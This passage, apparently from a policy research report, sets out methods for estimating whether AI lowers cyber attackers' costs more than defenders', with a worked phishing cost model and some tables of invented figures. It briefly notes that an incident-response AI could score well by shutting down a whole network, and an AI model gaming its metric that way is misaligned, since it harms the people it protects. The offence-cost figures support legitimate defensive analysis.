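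The timing is a bigger problem, because criminals would have had to adopt ChatGPT within days to cause a sudden jump. Hao and colleagues found that AI's share of malicious email grew steadily after ChatGPT's release, so if AI increased crime, one would expect a slow climb. Many of the attacks reported to AbuseIPDB also involve little or no writing. Some users' security systems report to the site automatically, so a few large new users could raise the total by themselves.

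The cryptocurrency data have an obvious rival explanation. The exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release, and its customers were desperate to get their money back. That could have made them easier to defraud and made other people more willing to report scams. Controlling for Bitcoin's price wouldn't remove this effect.

Luu and Samuel note that a control series would strengthen this kind of analysis, but they didn't use one, and they advise caution about causes. Another useful check would be to rerun the model with false release dates for ChatGPT, such as March or July 2022. If the false dates often produced jumps as large as the real one, the jump at the real date would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

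### Comparing languages

A better design is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that AI should affect strongly with the change in a group it should affect less. The second group serves as the counterfactual, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

Researchers could compare phishing across languages. Criminals have long had plenty of usable phishing text in English, but foreign gangs wrote badly in some less widely spoken languages. If AI's ability to write has increased phishing, phishing in those languages should have grown faster than in English. The figures below are invented.

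| Phishing reports per million people (invented) | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Finnish | 40 | 72 | +80% |

A before-and-after study of Finnish alone would credit AI with an 80% rise. But English reports rose by 30%, perhaps because of cheap domains and rented phishing services. If Finnish reports had grown at the same rate without AI, they would have reached 52. They reached 72, which is 38% more. In logarithms:

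ln(72 ÷ 40) − ln(130 ÷ 100) = 0.588 − 0.262 = 0.325

The estimate assumes that, without AI, reports in both languages would have grown by the same percentage. If they would have grown by the same number instead, Finnish reports would have reached 70, and AI would have added only two. Researchers should check which assumption fits the years before AI. If Finnish reports were already growing 20% faster than English ones over an equally long period, AI's apparent effect would fall from 38% to 15%.

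AI probably helped criminals write English too, in which case comparing Finnish with English reports understates its effect. If AI raised English reports by 10%, it would have raised Finnish reports by 52%. Other changes could affect only one of the languages. For example, a Finnish bank might weaken its login checks, or a phishing service might add Finnish templates written by a person. Researchers would therefore need to compare many languages, because even a million reports in two languages can't show whether something peculiar to Finland caused the difference. Translation software was also improving before ChatGPT, which could explain part of the difference.

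This example measures reports, so it doesn't show whether attacks became cheaper. The same calculation using the prices criminals pay for Finnish and English phishing pages would come closer to measuring cost.

### Comparing crimes that need more or less writing

Researchers could also compare crimes that need a lot of writing, such as romance fraud, with crimes that need hardly any, such as trying stolen passwords on other websites. AI that writes text should help criminals more with the first kind. AI agents can also write code and run tools, which could help with the second kind, so this comparison is cleaner for 2023 than for 2026.

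Comparing two types of crime can exaggerate AI's effect, because criminals can move between them. Suppose each type starts with 1,000 cases, and AI leads password thieves to commit 100 romance frauds instead of 100 thefts. There are now 1,100 romance frauds and 900 password thefts, so romance fraud has risen 22% relative to password theft, although the total hasn't changed. Cryptocurrency could also distort the comparison, because it makes the proceeds of romance fraud easier to cash out.

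### Using sudden changes in access

An event study examines the weeks around a sudden change and assumes nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Model releases are poorly suited to this method because criminals take months to adopt new models, and companies now release them so often that the effects overlap.

Restrictions on access may be more informative. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. If criminals in Italy relied on it, their output should have dropped compared with that of criminals in similar countries. But they could have kept using it by hiding their location, and many people who target Italians live elsewhere. No drop could mean that AI wasn't useful or that criminals quickly found a substitute.

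Seizures of criminal services could help separate the effect of AI from that of phishing-as-a-service. When police and companies disrupted Tycoon 2FA in March 2026, its customers still had chatbots but lost part of their rented infrastructure, at least briefly. A large drop in their phishing would suggest that the service mattered more than the chatbots' help with writing. Phishing through other services could be the control group, but some of Tycoon's customers probably moved to those services, which would make the drop look too large.

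### Randomised trials on both sides

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. To study both sides, researchers could hire professional testers to attack copies of the same company network, and randomly give AI to half of the attacking teams and half of the defending teams. The results might look like this, again with invented figures.

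| Attacker's cost per success (invented) | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | $100 | $200 |
| Attackers with AI | $40 | $120 |

Suppose AI makes successful attacks 60% cheaper against defenders without AI and 40% cheaper against defenders with it, but a successful attack costs 20% more when both sides have AI than when neither does. A trial that included only defenders without AI would find the 60% saving and miss the 20% increase. Researchers would also have to record what each defending team spent, because defenders may have spent heavily to raise the attackers' costs.

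Such a trial would also have limits. Testers aren't criminals and don't have to launder money, and a week-long trial gives neither side much time to adapt. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would be expensive.

The published experiments cover parts of this design. Heiding and colleagues randomised attackers' use of AI, and Bono randomised defenders' use. Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger phishing trial, but the groups that received different emails weren't fully comparable. Nobody seems to have published a trial that varies AI on both sides at once, or used differences between languages to estimate what AI saves phishers.

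## How to estimate the shift, with a worked example

Estimating the shift takes seven steps. Researchers pick one crime, one type of attacker and one type of defender, list what each side pays for, and measure how AI changes each cost. They then add the costs that AI can't reduce, allow for people who don't use AI, and calculate the shift with an uncertainty range. Finally, they compare the result with data on prices, exposure and losses that they didn't use in the calculation. There is enough data on phishing to try all seven steps, although several inputs are guesses.

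### Picking the two sides

Lohn distinguishes six kinds of attacker, including nation states, criminals, thrill seekers and insiders, and expects AI to affect them differently. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* separates contests between one attacker and one defender from the balance across cyberspace as a whole. If AI cuts fraudsters' costs by 90% and doesn't change spy agencies' costs, an average would be wrong for both, so each pair of attacker and defender needs its own estimate.

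In the phishing estimate, the attackers are criminals who email bank customers and make $136 from each successful attack, the payoff in Heiding and colleagues' profit model. The defenders are the mail providers, banks and takedown companies that protect those customers. They count as one defender because otherwise a bank could appear to save money by driving criminals to its competitors.

### Listing the costs

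The attacker pays for research, writing, domains, hosting, sending and cash-out. The defenders pay for filters, staff who check alerts, takedowns, login checks and fraud controls. Refunds to customers are losses, so they don't count toward the defenders' costs.

Damage that the defence itself causes belongs on the list. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) penalises the defender when an attacker reads or alters data, and also when the defence takes a machine out of service. The penalty for restricting a machine's outside connections is half the penalty for shutting it down. Without the penalty for lost service, an AI that switched off the whole network would get an excellent score. In phishing, the equivalents are genuine emails that end up in the junk folder and honest payments that banks freeze.

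Costs on the same side need a common unit before they can be added up. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoy systems by the attacker resources they waste, divided by what they cost the defender. But it counts attacker resources in both time and number of commands, and defender costs in storage, electricity and analysts' minutes. Each side's items can be converted to money if they all have prices. The two sides can use different units from each other, because the shift compares each side's new costs only with its own old ones. For example, a 20% fall in analysts' hours and a 20% fall in a phisher's dollars are both a fall of 0.22 in the natural logarithm of cost.

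### Measuring what AI changes

The measurement has to compare the same task with and without AI, and it can go out of date within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation RAND gave AI chatbots to a randomly chosen half of 157 people attempting practice attacks. Most of the differences in success were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI agents available in April 2026 on the same challenges. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

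A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's test on a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap between it and other models. Guo and colleagues tested one coding agent on both attack and defence, but it lacked specialised tools, especially for defence. A fair comparison gives both sides the best tools they could realistically get.

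The next step is to consider the costs that AI can't reduce. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the bottlenecks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In phishing, the most likely bottleneck is cash-out.

Adoption enters through a weighted average:

new average cost = (1 − a) × cost without AI + a × cost with AI

Here *a* is the share of successful attacks that come from criminals who use AI. If an attack costs $316 without AI and $111 with it, and half of the successes involve AI, the average cost is $213. The attacker's log saving is then 0.39, compared with 1.04 if everyone used AI. The defender's saving needs the same adjustment for partial AI use.

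### The phishing estimate

The figures for the attacker come mostly from the 2024 spear-phishing experiment. The defender's savings are assumptions, because no trial has measured how much it costs a defender to keep losses constant.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human work per individual email | 30 minutes | Assumed in the profit model; four timed attempts averaged 34 |
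| Human work per AI email | 1 minute | Assumed; the automated tool needed none |
| Click rates, human and AI | 54.2% and 53.8% | Measured on about 25 people each |
| Conversion rate | 2.35% | Borrowed from legitimate marketing |
| Wage | $5.47 an hour | Russian average, assumed to apply to phishers |
| Domains and computing | 1 cent per email, plus 4 cents for AI | Estimated from market prices and the researchers' own spending |
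| Cash-out per success | $0, $13.60 or $100 | Assumed; $13.60 is a money mule's 10% commission |
| People who receive the same text | 1 or 25 | Assumed |
| Attackers who use AI | All | Assumed |
| Defenders' saving | 5%, 20% or 50% | Assumed |

Defenders would save about 5%, the low figure, if AI cut the work of sorting reported emails by 80%, this work made up 10% of their costs, and six in ten defenders used the AI. A 30% time saving on two-thirds of all defence work would give the middle figure of 20%. The high figure of 50% would require AI to halve all defence costs, including takedowns and fraud controls, and no trial has shown a saving close to that. In natural logarithms, the three savings are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.69.

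Each figure in the last three columns is the attacker's log saving minus the defenders'. A positive number favours attackers.

| Without AI → with AI | Cash-out | Attacker's log saving | Low defender saving | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person researches each victim → AI does | $0 | 2.96 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.27 |
| Person researches each victim → AI does | $100 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
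| Person writes one text for 25 people → AI researches each victim | $0 or $100 | About 0 | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Person writes one text for 25 people → AI does | $13.60 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| Person writes one text for 25 people → AI does | $100 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.62 |

The calculated saving in the third row is negative, at −0.17 without cash-out and −0.02 with it, but the table uses zero because a criminal wouldn't switch to a method that costs more. The last two rows assume that an AI-written group email takes a minute to check and gets as many clicks as the expert's. Heiding and colleagues didn't test this, but in the trial at a university with 9,000 employees, AI templates did about as well as professional ones.

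The range runs from −0.69, where the defenders' costs halve and the attacker saves nothing, to 2.91, where the attacker's costs fall about 18 times as far as the defenders' do.

### Which input changes the sign

Whether the shift favours attackers or defenders depends most on what the criminal did before he had AI. It favours attackers in all six cases where he researched every victim himself, but defenders in all three where he sent one text to 25 people and now uses AI to research each of them.

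The first comparison makes little sense for thefts of $136, because researching victims by hand cost $216 per success and a criminal seeking profit would not have done it. AI makes such attacks profitable for the first time, which harms new victims, but the criminal hasn't saved $205 on something he used to do. The top two rows fit better where one success pays thousands of dollars, as in business email compromise.

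The last two rows are more realistic for someone who robs bank customers in bulk, and in those rows the cost of cash-out matters most. With the middle defender saving, the shift favours attackers if cash-out costs less than about $32 per success and defenders if it costs more. This threshold falls to about $7 with the high defender saving and rises to $154 with the low one, which is more than the theft brings in.

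Larger mailings reduce the attacker's saving further. Suppose 1,000 people get the same text, 4% of them click (roughly the rate for generic emails in the German university trial), and the mule takes $13.60. AI then saves the attacker about 10%. That falls between the low and middle estimates of the defender's saving, so even the direction of the shift is uncertain.

The age and size of the 2024 experiment matter less than one might expect. If the true click rates were 71% for the human emails and 35% for the AI ones, the top saving would fall from 2.96 to 2.26. With cash-out at $100, a newer model that wrote equally good emails at no cost would raise the saving in the second row only from 1.04 to 1.15.

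AI could also make defence more expensive, for instance by producing emails that take longer to check. If defenders' costs rose by 10%, the shift would be 0.10 higher than the attacker's saving, and every row would favour attackers.

### Checking the estimate against other data

The estimate uses the first three indicators below. The last three should be kept out of it so that they can be used to check it.

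| Indicator | Formula | Data source | How often | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per success | Total cost ÷ attacks that pay off | Trials, seized criminal records | Yearly, and after major model releases | Trials leave out cash-out |
| Conversion rate | Paying victims ÷ deceived victims | Banks, seized phishing servers | Quarterly | Many victims never report |
| Defence cost at fixed losses | Hours × wage + tools + side effects, with losses held constant | Security teams, mail providers, banks | Quarterly | Budgets also follow fear and fashion |
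| Price of a working kit | Cheapest kit that gets into a typical account | Test purchases | Monthly | Sellers may keep savings as profit |
| Exposure | Sum over all sites of visits before blocking or removal | Browser makers, impersonated companies | Monthly | Undiscovered sites are missing |
| Loss rate | Phishing losses ÷ value of online payments | Banks, victim surveys | Yearly | A few huge losses dominate |

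The expected direction of each indicator should be written down before anyone looks at the data.

| Indicator | AI favours attackers | AI favours defenders | AI changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per success | Falls faster than defence cost | Rises, or falls more slowly than defence cost | Steady |
| Conversion rate | Rises | Falls | Steady |
| Defence cost at fixed losses | Steady or rises | Falls | Steady |
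| Price of a working kit | Falls | Rises | Steady |
| Exposure | Rises | Falls | Steady |
| Loss rate | Rises | Falls | Steady |

No single row is enough to estimate the shift, because each can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Exposure and losses can also change when attackers and defenders have equal savings, even though the shift is then zero.

According to Google, the time attackers took to exploit newly disclosed flaws fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) count this as good news, because faster patching may have forced attackers to hurry. But the fall could also mean that attackers had become more capable.

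The security company Cobalt found that defenders' median time to resolve serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. Defenders therefore became about three times faster while attackers became about 13 times faster, which looks much less encouraging than the defenders' figure alone. However, the two series cover different flaws, and most of the change came before generative AI was useful for this work.

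Only one of the three checks can be done for phishing, because nobody has published a series of quality-adjusted kit prices or of total exposure. APWG counted almost the same number of attacks in 2025 as in 2024, which fits the rows near zero better than the top row. But a shortage of money mules could have kept the count flat even if attacks got much cheaper. Phishing losses reported to the FBI tripled in the same year, which fits the top row better, though a few large cases could explain the increase.

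### The same table for software flaws

Software flaws present the opposite problem from phishing. There are many recent prices for AI's work on them, but hardly anyone has recorded what the same work cost without AI.

| Cost item | Figure with AI | Missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds a new flaw | $4.24 for one known flaw in Chrome | Cost of a search when nobody knows whether a flaw is there |
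| Attacker exploits a published flaw | $2.77 per flaw reproduced, with a 51% success rate | An expert's cost for the same flaws |
| Attacker breaks into a network | $168 on AISI's simulated network | An expert's cost there, and AI's cost against active defenders |
| Attacker turns access into money | None | Cost with and without AI |
| Developer checks a reported flaw | None | Hours per report, with and without AI |
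| Developer writes a patch | $152 per task in DARPA's contest | Developers' cost for the same tasks, and time to review the patch |
| Organisations install the patch | None | Hours per system, with and without AI |

The $2.77 figure comes from SafeBreach (2026), which took it from a 2025 paper. Murphy and Stone see skilled labour as the bottleneck in these attacks, so the expert's time is the most important cost missing from the attacker's side. With an invented $4,960 for the expert's time on AISI's network and $5,000 for extortion and laundering, the attacker's log saving would be 0.66. Defenders would have to cut their costs by 48% to match it.

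Installing patches is probably the defender's largest cost and the one with the worst data. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of about two weeks to patch a typical serious flaw, but the estimate needs paid hours, and most of those two weeks may be waiting. The estimate also needs to include work that AI creates for defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the patches they offer to software projects. That research estimates that such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them.

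SafeBreach says that attackers exploit the worst flaws an average of seven days before a patch is available or the flaw is public. A series used as a check would leave out the most dangerous attacks if it measured time only from publication.

### How other frameworks compare

The National Academies pointed out that there is no widely accepted framework, and cybersecurity in general also lacks reliable metrics. In a brief, their experts asked which metrics could track the advantage between attackers and defenders, and several groups have proposed partial answers.

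*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) comes closest. They suggest tracking attack costs the way statisticians track inflation, with a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing. They looked for the stages of each type that cost attackers the most, then tested a model on 50 challenges related to those stages. They aim to give each model a "cost differential score".

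The basket weights each crime by how common it is, which would be a good way to combine estimates for separate crimes. But the published results include only success rates and a chart of possible savings, not amounts of money. The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and is now far out of date. The score also covers only attackers, so a model that halved everyone's costs would look as dangerous as one that halved only attackers' costs.

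Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate harm instead of cost. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these numbers in one scenario, and language models simulating experts did the same for all nine scenarios. AI available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

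Murray and colleagues also have a better way of handling uncertainty than three columns. Each expert gives a range for every input, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range to produce a full spread of results. The phishing estimate could use the same method, but somebody would have to measure the ranges first. Random draws between two guesses about the cost of cash-out would look precise without adding any information. Their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, which suggests that quantities should come from records where possible.

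Healey and Jain cover defenders better than either of these. They group indicators under threat, vulnerability and consequence, and state how each should change if defenders are gaining. In their data, the threat and vulnerability indicators mostly improved, while losses mostly got worse. Their framework tracks the overall balance, so isolating AI's effect would still require a comparison group.

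### The data that would help most

The missing data can be ranked by how far each unknown moves the result.

| Missing data | Effect on the log saving | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people received each phishing text before AI | Attacker's saving is anywhere from 0 to 2.96, without cash-out | Mail providers |
| Transaction prices, above all for cash-out | Attacker's saving is 2.96 at $0 and 1.04 at $100 | Police with seized chats and servers, banks that trace mules |
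| Conversion rates | Attacker's saving is 1.88 at a rate of 0.6% and 0.46 at 7.9%, with $100 cash-out | Banks, police |
| Defender hours | Defenders' saving is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69 | Security teams, mail providers, banks |
| Full site-lifetime records | Less than 0.01 | Hosts, registrars, browser makers, takedown companies |

Mail providers could settle the first question fairly easily, because they can count how many customers received nearly identical messages. But they would need records from before late 2022, which they may have deleted. Records of analysts' hours from that period may also be gone.

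Site lifetimes come last because a replacement site costs only cents per paying victim. They still matter for the exposure check, because without them nobody can tell whether cheaper attacks reach more people.

Experiments can't replace the banks' figures. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* asked participants how suspicious the emails looked, because sending real attacks to the people it had profiled raised serious ethical concerns. No ethics board would let researchers steal people's money to measure how often stolen details lead to losses. A bank could publish the share of customers who entered their details on a known phishing page and then lost money, without naming anyone.

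AI companies hold records of misuse, but rarely of its results. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. If it included costs and outcomes, researchers could compare criminals who use AI with similar ones who don't.

### When each side responds

One objection to any such estimate is that defenders will improve their filters once AI phishing spreads, which will raise the attacker's cost per success again.

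*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives a simple condition for when attackers give up. Attacks stop paying when the share that defenders block is greater than

1 − cost of an attack ÷ benefit if nobody blocks it

In the phishing estimate, an AI email costs 14 cents. If cash-out costs $100, each success leaves the phisher $36, so an email that nobody blocks earns about 46 cents on average. Defenders therefore have to block 69% of the emails to make phishing unprofitable. If AI halves the cost of an email again, they have to block 84%. The cost of going from 69% to 84% is part of the new defence cost, and leaving it out makes defenders look better off than they are.

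Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that every attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker's method and block it in future. If a criminal uses cheap AI to send ten times as many emails, each method may stop working sooner.

Researchers should publish two figures, one for the first effect of AI and one for the effect after both sides have had time to respond. The second figure requires trials with an opponent who fights back. Sperisen and colleagues call for active defenders in tests of attacking AI, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents on both sides of live contests. Researchers can also repeat the estimate each year and add the results, because the shifts are logarithms. For example, a shift of 0.8 in the first year and −0.3 in the second gives a net shift of 0.5 in the attackers' favor.

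This doesn't help with forecasts. Nobody can measure a response that hasn't happened yet, so an estimate made in 2026 describes 2026.

### Rare disasters

A second objection is that averages hide the attacks people fear most. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid hackers $19 million in 2026. That equals about 140,000 thefts of $136, before counting lost business and recovery costs. An estimate based on typical phishing would barely change if such attacks became twice as common.

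Part of the remedy is to estimate them separately, each with its own attackers, targets and costs. Defence cost also needs a second condition, that defenders should have to keep the chance of a very large loss, as well as average losses, at the old level. Otherwise, a company could save money by dropping its backups, and its defence would seem cheaper until it needed them.

But disastrous attacks are too rare to check the result against. If attacks on a certain scale happen once a decade on average, two or more will occur in about 26% of decades by chance alone. If AI doubled the risk, it might take several decades of counting attacks to be sure. The best warning available is probably the cost of carrying out such an attack in a realistic test, though this can't show how often anyone will try.
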